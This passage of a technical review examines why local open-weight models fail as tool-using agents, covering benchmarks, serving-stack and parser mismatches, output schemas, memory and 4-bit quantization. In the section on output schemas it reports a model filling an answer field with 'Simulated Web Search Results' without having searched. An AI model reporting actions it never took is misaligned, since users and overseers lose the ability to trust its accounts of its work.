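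Kasnesis and colleagues then ran the live system in one of the buildings, and a person judged the outcome of 46 requests. Of these, 40 succeeded when Sonnet made every call, 39 when Sonnet only planned and wrote code (at 28% of the cost), and 36 when local models did everything. Most of the gap between the all-Sonnet and all-local setups was in scheduled and reactive automations, where Sonnet succeeded on 15 of 20 and the local models on 12. On immediate commands, Sonnet succeeded on 25 of 26 and the local models on 24.

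The sample is small and the judge knew which setup was running, but the result agrees with *AgentFloor* that small models can handle short, well-defined calls. It doesn't show that they can run a long agent loop, where the model has to choose which kind of call comes next. Here the surrounding software made that choice.

### Long tasks and newer closed models

*K2-Horizon* also compares several models from 2026 on long tasks. The table shows results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the τ³-bench banking tasks. In Terminal-Bench 2.1, the agent works in a live terminal session, often for dozens of turns. The "effort" setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

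| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (%) | τ³-bench banking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, extra-high effort | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B, high effort | 51.7 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 44.9 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 43.4 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, medium effort | 53.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum effort | 80.9 | 31.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, maximum effort | 80.5 | 37.3 |

Qwen3.8-27B is level with the two closed models on terminal work and well ahead of them on banking. The K2 team had no obvious reason to favor a rival's model, and its Terminal-Bench score for Qwen3.8-27B is higher than the 73.0% Qwen reported. Qwen's tests also show fast progress from Qwen3.6-27B, which scored 63.4%.

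The other consumer-sized models in the table score roughly 30 points below the closed models at maximum effort. Muse Glimmer scores 28 points below Qwen3.8-27B on Terminal-Bench, although Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) describes it as built for agents.

Reasoning effort strongly affects these comparisons. GPT-5.6 Luna scores almost 28 points higher at maximum effort than at medium, so comparing Qwen3.8-27B with Luna at medium would make Qwen look far superior. A home user would also wait longer for the extra reasoning.

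The two closed models in the table aren't the strongest available. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) includes stronger ones, but its general-purpose open model of this size is the older Qwen3.5-27B. On APEX-Agents, a test of professional work with office tools, Qwen3.5-27B completed 12.7% of the tasks, compared with 37.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.7% for Claude Opus 5. The gap was smaller on Claw-Eval, which counts a task only if the model succeeds three times in a row. Qwen3.5-27B scored 52.0% there, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.2% for Claude Opus 5.

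The gaps are largest for older open models. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) requires a model to plan with a very large collection of tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77% of the tasks, Qwen3-32B solved 2.8%, and Qwen3-8B solved none. In *MyPCBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 55.4% of the tasks perfectly, about seven times the rate of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

A moderate difference in ability at each stage can produce a gap this wide. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) split long terminal tasks into segments and measured how often a model passed each segment it reached. The average was 88% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 74% for GLM-5.3-Flash, the weakest of the six models. Over six segments, these rates compounded to 47% and 16%.

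The best closed models also fail many long tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 77 terminal tasks, and 16.8% of the runs passed. GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 37 tasks. A low score on tasks this long is therefore normal, so the claim that open-weight models are weak depends on how far they score below the best model.

None of these comparisons includes both the newest small models and the newest closed ones, so the size of the gap between them is unknown. The ranking among small models may also have changed already. *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Inkling 2 Mini, released on 20 November, beat Qwen3.8-27B at coding in the developer's tests.

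### What three programmers experienced

Three programmers who wrote about their work with local models in June and July 2026 reached quite different verdicts. Boykis (2026), in *Running local models is good now*, was enthusiastic. Ellis, in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*, found his model valuable for some jobs but wouldn't leave it to do a long one unsupervised. Böckeler (2026), in *Experiences with local models for coding*, called her trials frustrating and the results sometimes confusing. These are individual experiences, with few repeated runs and no common set of tasks.

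| Programmer | Hardware | Main model | Harness | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boykis | 2022 Mac with 64 GB | Gemma 4 26B A4B | Pi | Small Python jobs, such as splitting a script into modules and writing tests |
| Ellis | Two RTX 3090 cards, later one RTX 6000 Pro with 96 GB | Qwen3.6-27B | OpenCode | Go programs and analysis of customers' data |
| Böckeler | Two Macs with 48 and 64 GB | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | OpenCode and Pi | Two charts in JavaScript, short scripts and small changes to existing code |

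Much of the disagreement comes from differences in people's tasks and expectations. Boykis estimated, without measuring, that her local agent had about 75% of the accuracy and speed of frontier models. She described her tasks as nothing groundbreaking, and she was also comparing the agent with local models from six months earlier, which couldn't do such work at all.

Ellis was comparing his Qwen model with Claude, which he can give a vague bug report and leave to work for 15 minutes. Qwen was useful to him on narrower jobs, especially with data that he wouldn't send to an outside company. Its analysis of one customer's usage records showed that the customer had been underpaying by a factor of four to five. The money he recovered paid for his graphics card, which cost about $12,000.

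The same model got stuck on open-ended work. When Ellis asked it to suggest new commands for a program, it repeated the same few suggestions for half an hour. When he asked it to add an option to a whole set of commands, it managed the first one or two, then had trouble with a warning message, corrupted a file and kept going. He ran the model at 8 bits with its full context window, so heavy compression was probably not the cause. He noticed more looping after he turned reasoning back on. The K2 team also saw loops in its small models and attributed them to extensive training on long tasks.

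Chance also explains some of the disagreement, as Böckeler's trials show. She asked several models to sort a bar chart and label it with running percentages. When she worked with them by hand, Gemma 4 26B A4B did everything she asked, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B needed 15 minutes of corrections. When she automated the test and allowed no corrections, Gemma failed all three of its runs and Qwen succeeded in both of its runs. On another chart, Qwen failed five of seven automated runs on one laptop but only once on the other with the same model settings, and she couldn't explain the difference.

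Böckeler concluded that local models were "very far away" from the larger ones she was used to. She now uses Qwen for small, straightforward tasks, often with a plan from a bigger model. Yet her colleague Jigar Jani does almost all his coding with the same model on a 48 GB MacBook. He has kept improving his harness with tools that help the model search the code, and he stresses the importance of reviewing its work. All these trials predate Qwen3.8-27B.

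One of Böckeler's failures may have been due more to the agent setup than to the model's coding ability. In her manual trials of the second chart, which required changes to a single file, she gave up on the agents after 8 to 12 minutes. She then pasted the whole file into an ordinary chat window, with no harness or tools, and had a working chart in about six minutes. *AgentHorizon* (2026) reports a similar pattern in judging whether another agent had completed its task. Qwen3.6-27B judged better when it received the material directly in its prompt than when it worked through OpenCode, whereas GPT-5.5 judged better through its own harness, Codex CLI.

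## How much of the failure lies in the software around the model?

The software around a model can record a correct tool call as a failure, and a bad enough mismatch between the two gives a capable model a score of zero. Fixing the mismatch usually restores the calls, but it closes anywhere from almost none to most of the gap in task completion, depending on what else the model gets wrong.

### How a correct call gets lost

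The chat template and the tool-call parser have to match the model's training and each other. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) measured the effect of a mismatch by running Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an older coding model, on simple Python questions from the Berkeley leaderboard. The same weights scored 0% with the template and parser recommended for the Qwen2.5 family and 96% with a template and parser made for the coding version.

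In a larger set of 200 replies under the standard setup, 166 contained a call in JSON, but the parser found none of them. Replacing only the template or only the parser recovered no calls, while replacing both recovered calls in 196 of 200 replies. Someone who debugs by changing one setting at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

The mismatch also hid the benefit of a larger model. On 100 programming problems, the server recognized no calls from any version of Qwen2.5-Coder between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, but the number of replies containing a call it missed rose from 0 for the smallest version to 80 for the largest.

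Much smaller mismatches can also break tool calls. According to *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* (2026), adding any system message to that model's prompt garbled its replies when it tried to make several calls at once. In a separate bug report, about a quarter of the model's calls had a stray space in the opening marker, so the parser missed them. *IntentKV* (2026) reports that GLM-4-9B's output was unusable because the available parser was written for the notation of a later GLM release. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions parsers that could produce invalid calls when the server sent more than one token at a time.

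OpenAI's gpt-oss models were trained on the harmony format, but most harnesses expect a different standard, so the server has to translate. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) traces two kinds of broken tool call to this translation. Some had no arguments, and others had formatting markers inside the tool's name.

### One model on several servers

Serving programs differ even in whether they accept a request that includes tools. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, sent the same kind of request to four of them. Ollama rejected it for Phi-3 and Gemma 3 before either model ran, while llama.cpp, another program for home machines, ran both models from the same files. vLLM, which is common in data centres, rejected every such request until the researchers started it with two extra options. SGLang, a similar program, accepted the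 request but returned the tool call as ordinary text unless the researchers specified a parser.

Their harness made the refusals hard to notice. After several retries, it saved a generic error message as if the model had written it. Anyone counting tool calls in the saved trajectories would have scored Phi-3 at 0%, although the model had never received the question.

Even with acceptance by the server, results depended on how the model received its tool instructions. When Tang and Zheng added a written list of tools and an example of the call format to the prompt, the share of valid calls from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder rose from 23% to 82%. The same addition raised Llama 3.2 3B from 60% to 82%, but its share fell to 44% when the written list replaced the server's own tool channel. These rates are imprecise because they come from only eight episodes per model, and Ollama's refusals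 may differ in other versions.

The best test by a model's own developer is the *K2 Vendor Verifier* from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes Kimi K2. This open-weight model is far too large for a home machine, but it runs on some of the same serving programs. In November 2025, Moonshot AI sent 4,000 requests to its own service and to other servers. The table gives some of the results for the September version of the model. A call is valid if its arguments fit the tool's description.

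| Server | Replies with tool calls | Valid (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100 |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100 |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76 |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 73 |
| Together | 1,266 | 72 |
| Nebius | 644 | 84 |

Moonshot sells its own service and gains if rivals look unreliable. But several rivals also scored 100%, which makes the comparison more credible. Nebius's low number of calls is a separate fault, since a server can deliver valid calls and still lose half of those the model should make.

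vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* explains what went wrong on its server. At first only 218 calls succeeded, and an engineer found three causes:

- The server dropped the option that adds the marker for the model's turn. The model then continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying.
- The server converted empty messages into lists, and the template printed the code for the list into the prompt.
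- The parser expected call labels such as `functions.search:2`. When the model wrote `search:2`, the parser failed and discarded the call.

After repairs to the template and its settings, about 1,000 calls succeeded. The 76% in the table already includes this improvement. Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that weren't offered in the request. Moonshot's own service prevents these calls by restricting the tokens the model can produce.

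Some differences between servers have causes other than faulty code. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd benchmark results that users reported to wrong settings for the randomness of the output. Developers have begun to publish tests for such problems. Willison (2025) notes that OpenAI added one for gpt-oss so that hosting companies can check their tool-calling templates.

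In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) isolated the effect of the inference engine, the program that runs the model. They kept the weights, prompts, precision and hardware the same, turned off randomness, and compared five engines with a reference program. The largest difference was 16.6 points, for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on school mathematics. Large differences were rare, and in half of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, all scores were within about three points of each other. None of these benchmarks involved tools, but the results suggest that the engine's arithmetic matters much less than a wrong template or parser.

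### A database agent with 39 local models

The most detailed record of these failures on a home machine comes from tests of LibreDB Studio, an open-source program for working with databases. Its agent can inspect tables, run read-only queries and report the results. In *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent*, Bozoğlan, Gündoğdu and colleagues (2026) ran the agent with 39 open-weight models on a 64 GB MacBook, and with one hosted Google model for comparison. They collected 8,199 runs over eleven days.

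The agent has six kinds of task, and five of them require tools. To finish most of those five, the model has to call a reporting tool, and every claim in the report must cite a result from that run. The server checks the citations and rejects the call if any is wrong. A model can therefore do all the database work correctly and still fail at the last step. The reporting tool accounted for 69% of the 14,008 rejected calls.

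The model can be identified from the log in 4,951 runs. Of these, 2,100 failed on tasks with tools, and the researchers sorted these failures into four classes. Some failures fit two classes, so the shares depend on which condition the researchers checked first.

| Class | What happened | Time limit checked first (%) | Tool use checked first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | The model used tools but never got a result through | 36.2 | 36.2 |
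| Clock | The run reached a time or turn limit | 25.8 | 18.8 |
| Verification | The server took the report but judged the task unanswered | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| Capability | The model used no tool | 17.3 | 24.3 |

The overlapping runs had reached a limit without using a tool. Bozoğlan and colleagues prefer to count them as clock failures because almost all had also produced no text, as if the model had never started. They report 231 such runs, but their table implies 147. Transport is the largest class with either number, whichever order the classes are applied in.

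The ranking depends heavily on which models were tested. When the researchers repeatedly drew new samples from their set of models, transport came first in only 74.5% of the samples. The finding that most failures came from runs that had used at least one tool was much more stable. Those runs produced 1,590 of the 2,100 failures, and they produced the majority in 99.7% of the samples. ToolFailBench found the opposite, with skipped calls well ahead, but it counts a call written into the answer text as skipped.

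Many transport failures were small formatting errors. Of the 69 final replies the researchers read, 27 contained a complete tool call written as ordinary text, usually to the reporting tool. None of the 27 was valid JSON, in most cases because the model closed one list item twice.

Other calls had the right values in the wrong fields. One model recommended an index to speed up a query, with this call (shortened here):

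```json
{
  "change": "CREATE INDEX idx_employee_emp_no ON employee(emp_no);",
  "reason": "An index will make this query faster.",
  "evidence": {"source": "artifact", "correlationId": "772210b6..."}
}
```

The server required the kind of change in `change`, the SQL command in a separate field, and the explanation in `rationale`. It also required the evidence to be a list, even when there was only one item. The error message listed three fields as missing, although the call contained all three values, and the model sent the same arrangement four times.

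In another case, the server's rules were contradictory. A model with 3 billion parameters had to show a table with the tool `present_answer` and file a report with `compose_report`. It left the `presentation` field out of the `present_answer` call and put it in the `compose_report` call. The server rejected the `present_answer` call because the field was missing, and rejected the `compose_report` call with an instruction to remove the field. The run failed because it had no presented answer. The model failed all five runs on this kind of task, but it passed five in a row on every other kind. The captured data doesn't give the order of the calls, so it's unclear whether the instruction caused the model to drop the field.

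The researchers then made five changes to the server and left the models and prompts alone.

| Fault | Change to the server |
|---|---|
| A call appears in the answer text | Recognize it by the tool's name, even if the JSON is invalid |
| The SQL command is in the field for the kind of change | Work out the kind of change from the command |
| One field has the wrong name, or a single item isn't in a list | Rename the field if only one match is possible, and put the item in a list |
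| A field name is almost right | Correct it in simple calls instead of refusing them |
| A field belongs to a different tool | Give the name of that tool instead of an instruction to remove the field |

They retested six models on five runs of each kind of task:

| Model | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|
| granite4.2:3b | 21 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| mistral-nemo:12b | 18 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
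| llama3.1:8b | 10 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| cogito:8b | 0 of 30 | 21 of 30 |
| glm4 | 0 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| deepseek-r1:8b | 18 of 28 | 24 of 28 |

These gains are a poor estimate of how much the repairs would help in general. The researchers chose models for retesting because of their low scores, and low scores tend to rise on a second attempt by chance, though chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 0 to 21 passes. For three of the models, the earlier scores also combined runs from different days and settings. The first change had no measurable effect when tested separately. The researchers used one machine, one small database and one harness. All of them contribute to LibreDB Studio.

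The model also matters, because a misplaced field is the model's error even if a tolerant server can correct it. In their best sessions, five local models, including Qwen3 4B, passed all 30 runs, while Mistral 7B passed five. The hosted Google model passed 28.

The study also casts doubt on some reports that a model can't use tools. According to *IntentKV*, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo and Mistral Small 3.2 made no tool calls on its search tasks. In LibreDB Studio, each passed 23 to 25 runs in its best session. The tasks differed, but these models can clearly call tools in a suitable setup.

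### A memory setting that looked like a lack of ability

Bozoğlan and colleagues hadn't limited the context window, so Ollama gave each model its full advertised window. One model with 12 billion parameters took up 7.1 GB on disk but 51 GB of the laptop's memory, because Ollama reserved room for 262,144 tokens. Only 6% of the memory was free.

A 3-billion-parameter model then failed all five of its planning runs. Each run timed out at 90 seconds, and in an ordinary log these failures would have looked the same as those of a model that couldn't plan. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the same model used 5.1 GB and passed all five.

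The mistake is easy to repeat because Ollama's desktop program can restart its own server without the limit while the user believes the limited one is running. The only reliable check the researchers found was to look up the context size in Ollama's list of running models. All the failure shares above come from runs without the limit, so memory problems probably caused some of the clock failures.

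### How a required output format can block tools

Many programs need the model's final answer in a fixed JSON format so other software can read it. The harness can enforce this by sending an output schema, which lists the fields the answer must contain. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) found in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* that an output schema can stop tool calls completely. They call this *tool suppression* and discovered it when a company's agent stopped looking up customer information.

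They traced the cause through SGLang's code. The server turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which tokens may come next at each point in the reply. Before each token, it applies a token mask, which sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity and so makes its probability zero. A reply that fits the schema has to start with a curly bracket, so the mask rules out the angle bracket that starts a Qwen tool call, even if the model gives it a very high score.

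In a test of six open-weight models, including gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, every model called a tool in all five of its runs when given tools but no output schema. When given both, no model called a tool in any run. Most of these runs used a single prompt, but more than 200 other requests to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gave the same result. Even a schema with one to three fields stopped the calls, and requiring tool use in the request didn't restore them. Training on up to 6,000 examples didn't help either, because the mask that enforces the schema acts after the model has computed its scores.

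The replies could still look normal. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B filled one field with "Simulated Web Search Results" without having searched. Other replies had a field stating that a search was necessary, but no search followed.

Li and colleagues suggest that the models may also prioritize the format over the tools. They argue that the cause lies mainly in the models, because the calls disappeared on both SGLang and vLLM. This argument is weak, because both servers used xgrammar as their grammar software, and the mask alone would explain the missing calls. The closed GPT-5.4-mini kept calling tools with a schema in place, but OpenAI may enforce schemas differently. The researchers inspected the mask only for Qwen's notation, so the mask is a likely but unconfirmed cause of the missing calls in gpt-oss-20b.

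Their repair splits the work into two passes. In the first, the model can call tools and no schema is applied. In the second, the harness turns off the tools, adds the collected results to the prompt and applies the schema. In the company's agent, the share of runs with tool calls rose from 0% to 100%, and every answer still fitted the schema. The extra pass has to process a longer prompt, which takes time on a slow machine.

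A mask can also help if it applies to the tool call itself. In one of Wang and Sang's tests, Llama 3.1 8B had a tool for testing its code, but on 22 of 100 problems it tried to call the function it was supposed to write. When the server restricted calls to the available tool, these errors disappeared and the model solved 61 problems, up from 44. But when Tang and Zheng forced a valid call on every turn, the weaker models could no longer end the task, and one continued for 869 turns before the researchers stopped it.

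### How many tasks do the repairs recover?

Wang and Sang also tried their repaired template and parser on 115 retail tasks from τ-bench. Executed calls rose from 0 to 636, spread across 103 tasks, but solved tasks rose only from 7 to 10, which could be chance. On the base group of multi-turn conversations in the Berkeley leaderboard, the score rose from 0% to 19%. Even after its calls worked, this 7-billion-parameter model failed most tasks for other reasons.

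A broken parser can also prevent tool calls from running during training. Wang and Sang trained the model with reinforcement learning in two runs that differed only in the parser. The training software executed 10 tool calls in one run and 16,844 in the other, yet the trained models solved 430 and 427 of 542 programming tasks, respectively. There was only one run with each parser, and both were short, so longer training might still have produced a difference.

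The gpt-oss results better support the software explanation. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-20b solved 60.7% of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in open-source projects, but didn't publish the harness or tools it used. The larger gpt-oss-120b scored 62.4% in OpenAI's test but 26% on the public leaderboard, where it ran in a general-purpose harness. In that run, it tried 860 times to call `apply_patch`, an editing tool the harness didn't provide.

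Mavrin (2026), in *In harmony with gpt-oss*, ran gpt-oss-20b without any tools and recorded which ones it tried to call, to work out which it had learned in training. Mavrin then supplied those tools in a harness that uses the harmony format directly, and the model scored 60.4%, almost exactly the published figure. Mavrin changed the tools and the format together, so their separate effects are unknown. Mavrin also didn't test gpt-oss-20b in the general-purpose harness, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

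A harness can also compensate for the model's own errors. *forge* is an open-source program that recovers malformed tool calls and prompts the model to try again. According to its documentation, it raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from under 10% to 84% on 26 test scenarios. The scenarios are the project's own, so they probably favour its methods. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also improved, from 85% to 98% on an earlier version of the software, so the harness narrowed the gap between the two models without closing it.

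## What do 4-bit weights and limited memory cost an agent?

Home users mostly run 4-bit copies of models, so compression could explain failures that remain after the template and parser are fixed. In four studies from 2026, 4-bit weights rarely changed the final score by a detectable amount, but they sometimes changed how often a model called its tools and how many of those calls failed. A shortage of memory has more predictable effects. It limits how long a task can run and slows long sessions.

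### How much memory the weights and the cache take

A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes each) and about 13.5 GB at 4 bits. Real 4-bit files are larger because the format also stores scaling factors for small blocks of weights and may keep some parts at higher precision. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists 19.2 GB for the 4-bit version of the 31-billion-parameter model, compared with 15.5 GB by the simple calculation. The copy of this model that Böckeler downloaded took up 29 GB, although it was also labeled 4-bit.

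The KV cache comes on top. For each token in the context, it needs:

```
2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per value
```

The 2 is there because the model stores both a key and a value. Each layer stores one such pair per KV head, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key contains. A conventional model with 48 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 196,608 bytes (192 KiB) per token. That comes to 6 GiB at 32,768 tokens and 48 GiB at 262,144 tokens, almost four times the size of the 4-bit weights.

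Newer designs need much less cache memory. According to Qwen's model card, only 16 of Qwen3.6-27B's 64 layers use full attention, which needs a cache that grows with the text. The other 48 use linear attention, which condenses the earlier text into a fixed amount of memory. The full-attention layers each have 4 KV heads with a dimension of 256, so the cache takes 64 KiB per token, a third of the conventional example.

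The cache also slows generation, because the machine reads it and the active weights for every token. The table shows the upper limits on generation speed at a memory bandwidth of 300 GB per second, roughly that of Böckeler's laptops. It assumes 13.5 GB of weights and a 16-bit cache for both designs, and it leaves out techniques that draft several tokens at once.

| Tokens in context | Conventional cache (GiB) | Qwen3.6-27B cache (GiB) | Conventional limit (tokens per second) | Qwen3.6-27B limit (tokens per second) |
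|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 6 | 2 | 15 | 19 |
| 65,536 | 12 | 4 | 11 | 17 |
| 262,144 | 48 | 16 | 5 | 10 |

A 24 GB graphics card can hold the 4-bit Qwen model with 32,768 tokens of context, but not with its full context window, which would take about 31 GB in total.

Gemma 4 saves memory in a different way. Raschka explains in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* that 50 of the 60 layers in the 31-billion-parameter version attend only to the last 1,024 tokens, so their part of the cache soon stops growing. The other ten use the same stored data for keys and values. Google DeepMind puts the whole cache at 1.1 GB for a context of about 32,000 tokens, with 8 bits per value. But users get the full benefit only if their serving software supports the design. The 2026 paper *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* modified vLLM to keep a single copy of the shared data, which cut the cache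 by a factor of 1.34 to 1.40 in tests at 32,000 to 64,000 tokens.

A user can also compress the cache. Going from 16 to 4 bits would shrink it to about a quarter of its size, and *UltraQuant* (2026) develops a way to do this for agents with long contexts. Compression is risky for tool calling because some tokens tolerate it less well than others. *TriAxialKV* (2026) found that a token's sensitivity depends on how recent it is and on its role, such as whether it belongs to an instruction, a call's arguments or a tool's response. The method therefore gives some tokens 4 bits and others only 2.

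### Why agents use more memory than chats

*AgentServe* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the load that agents put on a single consumer graphics card. The model has to process a long prompt from scratch at the start of a session and more text with each tool result, but it often replies with only a short tool call. A chatbot writes longer replies and has no tool descriptions or results to process.

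Serving programs can keep the cache from one step to the next, so the model only has to process the new text. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), producing tokens took 91.0–98.6% of the model's time, and processing new input took the rest. Zhang and colleagues regard input as the main computing load, but they studied several agents on one card, where one agent's long first prompt delays the others. A home user with a single agent is probably closer to the first case, as long as the server keeps the cache. If memory runs short and the server discards it, the model has to process the whole history again.

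That processing puts a heavy load on a laptop. *AgentStop* (2026) monitored a coding agent on an M1 Max and found that GPU power use spiked whenever the model processed new text.

Böckeler found the default context window in local serving programs far too small for agentic coding. To save context, she turned off all optional tool add-ons, since each one adds a description. She also avoided Claude Code because she understood that its instructions take up a lot of room. On the 64 GB laptop, an 80-billion-parameter model solved her task much better than the smaller ones, but it crashed when she continued the conversation. The growing cache is a likely cause, since the model's file alone took 45 GB.

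When a conversation outgrows the context window, the harness has to remove part of it. The harness in *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) deletes the oldest model outputs and tool results once the text exceeds 32,768 tokens. An agent that loses an early result may have to repeat the call, or may continue without the information.

### An unchanged score with twice the rate of bad calls

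*Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on 4-bit weights. It compares 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions of the same models on τ²-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer. The study covers four models in retail and telecom and two more in telecom only, for a total of ten combinations of model and domain. Each version attempted 114 tasks four times. The model playing the customer stayed at 16 bits.

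The table shows the telecom results. A bad call here is a call to a tool that isn't on the agent's list.

| Model | Score at 16 bits (%) | Score at 4 bits (%) | Bad calls at 16 bits (%) | Bad calls at 4 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.7 | 65.4 | 19.5 | 38.3 |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 54.2 | 50.7 | 19.3 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3 | 96.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 98.2 | 96.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
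| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.2 | 96.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.6 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

None of the ten combinations showed a statistically significant change in score after correction for multiple comparisons. In seven of them, including Gemma 4 31B in telecom, the researchers could rule out a change of more than 7.5 points either way. In retail, the common error was a call with a customer or order that the tool couldn't find, and the rate of this error didn't change significantly for any model.

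The rate of bad calls rose significantly for two models on telecom tasks, Gemma 4 31B and, to a much smaller extent, Qwen3.5-27B. Gemma's bad calls rose from 649 at 16 bits to 1,646 at 4 bits. Almost all of them named real tools that belonged to the customer, such as `can_send_mms`, which checks whether the phone can send picture messages. The agent was supposed to ask the customer to use these tools. Compression made an existing confusion more frequent, as only 3 of the 1,646 calls named a tool that the 16-bit version had never tried. Gemma's rate at 8 bits was 17.0%, so the increase occurred between 8 and 4 bits.

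One pair of runs shows how this can make a task fail. A customer couldn't send picture messages, and both versions found that the phone was stuck on a slow 2G network. The 16-bit version asked the customer to run the phone's tools and solved the problem. The 4-bit version also got the customer to change the network setting, but it called `can_send_mms` itself four times and another of the phone's tools six times. The benchmark ends a run after ten failed calls, so the 4-bit run failed.

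The average number of failed calls per run rose from 1.45 at 16 bits to 3.64 at 4 bits, but only 46 of the 456 runs at 4 bits reached that limit, compared with 5 at 16 bits. At both precisions, 55% of runs with at least one failed call still succeeded. The limit was high enough that the 4-bit version could usually continue after its errors.

Jang and colleagues then rescored the same runs with lower limits on failed calls, counting a run as a success only if it had succeeded within the limit. The 16-bit version led by 1.3 points with a limit of ten failed calls, 7.5 points with five, and 16.7 points with two (roughly 57% to 40%). In the other nine combinations, the stricter limit widened the gap by at most 0.2 points.

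Which error allowance is more realistic depends on the harness. A call to a missing tool does no damage by itself, and a coding program at home may return an error message and let the model continue. The main drawback would then be slower runs, since the 4-bit Gemma made 29% more calls per run. A system that stops after one or two errors would fail many more tasks. The large hidden gap also comes from one combination and a recount of old runs, so new runs with an enforced two-error limit would be stronger evidence.

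### Why Qwen3.6 was unaffected

Jang and colleagues suggest an explanation based on how a model picks its next token. The model gives every possible token a score, and rounding the weights adds a small random error to each score. If the right tool name scores 10 and the closest wrong one scores 9.5, an error of 1 can reverse the choice, but it can't if the wrong one scores 4. Rounding should therefore do the most damage where the right token was only narrowly ahead.

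Qwen3.6-27B made only nine bad calls in all its 16-bit telecom runs, which suggests that it had few close decisions of this kind, while Gemma 4 31B apparently had many. The explanation also fits the finding that the 4-bit Gemma kept making the same mistakes as the original. The damage was not concentrated in the later turns, which counts against the competing idea that compression makes a model lose track of its instructions as the conversation grows.

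The evidence is indirect because the researchers didn't record the token scores. At 16 bits, Gemma 4 26B A4B made bad calls as often as the larger Gemma, but 4-bit weights had no significant effect on it. A high error rate before compression is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't predict the amount of damage. The researchers used one 4-bit recipe for the Gemma models and another for the Qwen models, and neither was the quantization-aware version that Google trains.

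The researchers added a software check that intercepted invalid calls and let the model try again up to three times. This raised the score of the 4-bit Gemma 4 31B by 5.9 points to 71.3%, above the 66.7% of the 16-bit version without the check. Recorded invalid calls dropped to 2.9%, partly because the check stops them before the benchmark can count them. No other model improved significantly.

### A sharp drop below 3 bits

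In *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, Prejzner (2026) tested three Polish-language models at even lower precision. The 67 tasks use five weather tools. Requests are mostly in Polish, while tool names and parameters are in English, so the model has to translate between them. All runs used a single gaming graphics card and a context window of only 8,192 tokens. The table gives the share of tasks passed.

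| Model | 8-bit (%) | 6-bit (%) | 5-bit (%) | 4-bit (%) | 3-bit (%) | 2-bit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 81 | 84 | 75 | 54 | 72 | 4 |
| Bielik-Minitron 7B | 45 | 46 | 52 | 51 | 46 | 15 |
| Llama-PLLuM 8B | 19 | 18 | 10 | 22 | 22 | 1 |

All three models collapsed between 3 and 2 bits, with no steady decline at higher precisions. Bielik 11B did worse at 4 bits than at 3, but the difference was no longer significant after Prejzner removed near-duplicate tasks and corrected for the number of comparisons. Each result comes from one run per task, and the study has no 16-bit baseline.

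At 2 bits, Bielik 11B usually answered immediately with an invented result, and in 15 cases it repeated the temperature from an example in its instructions. The 7B model typically took several steps before failing.

An earlier version of the test made the collapse seem to start between 4 and 3 bits, because some correct answers had decimals such as 7.76 and a model that rounded along the way failed. When Prejzner changed the numbers so that rounding no longer mattered, the collapse started one step lower.

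### Coding agents and temporary failures

In the November study *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob and colleagues gave four coding models a tool for running Python and tested them on 115 competition problems, three times each. They compared 16-bit weights with two common 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. No model lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, but a real loss would be difficult to detect because even the best model solved only 14% of the problems. That model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, dropped to about 11% with both methods, losing more than a fifth of its solutions, and one of the two drops narrowly missed significance.

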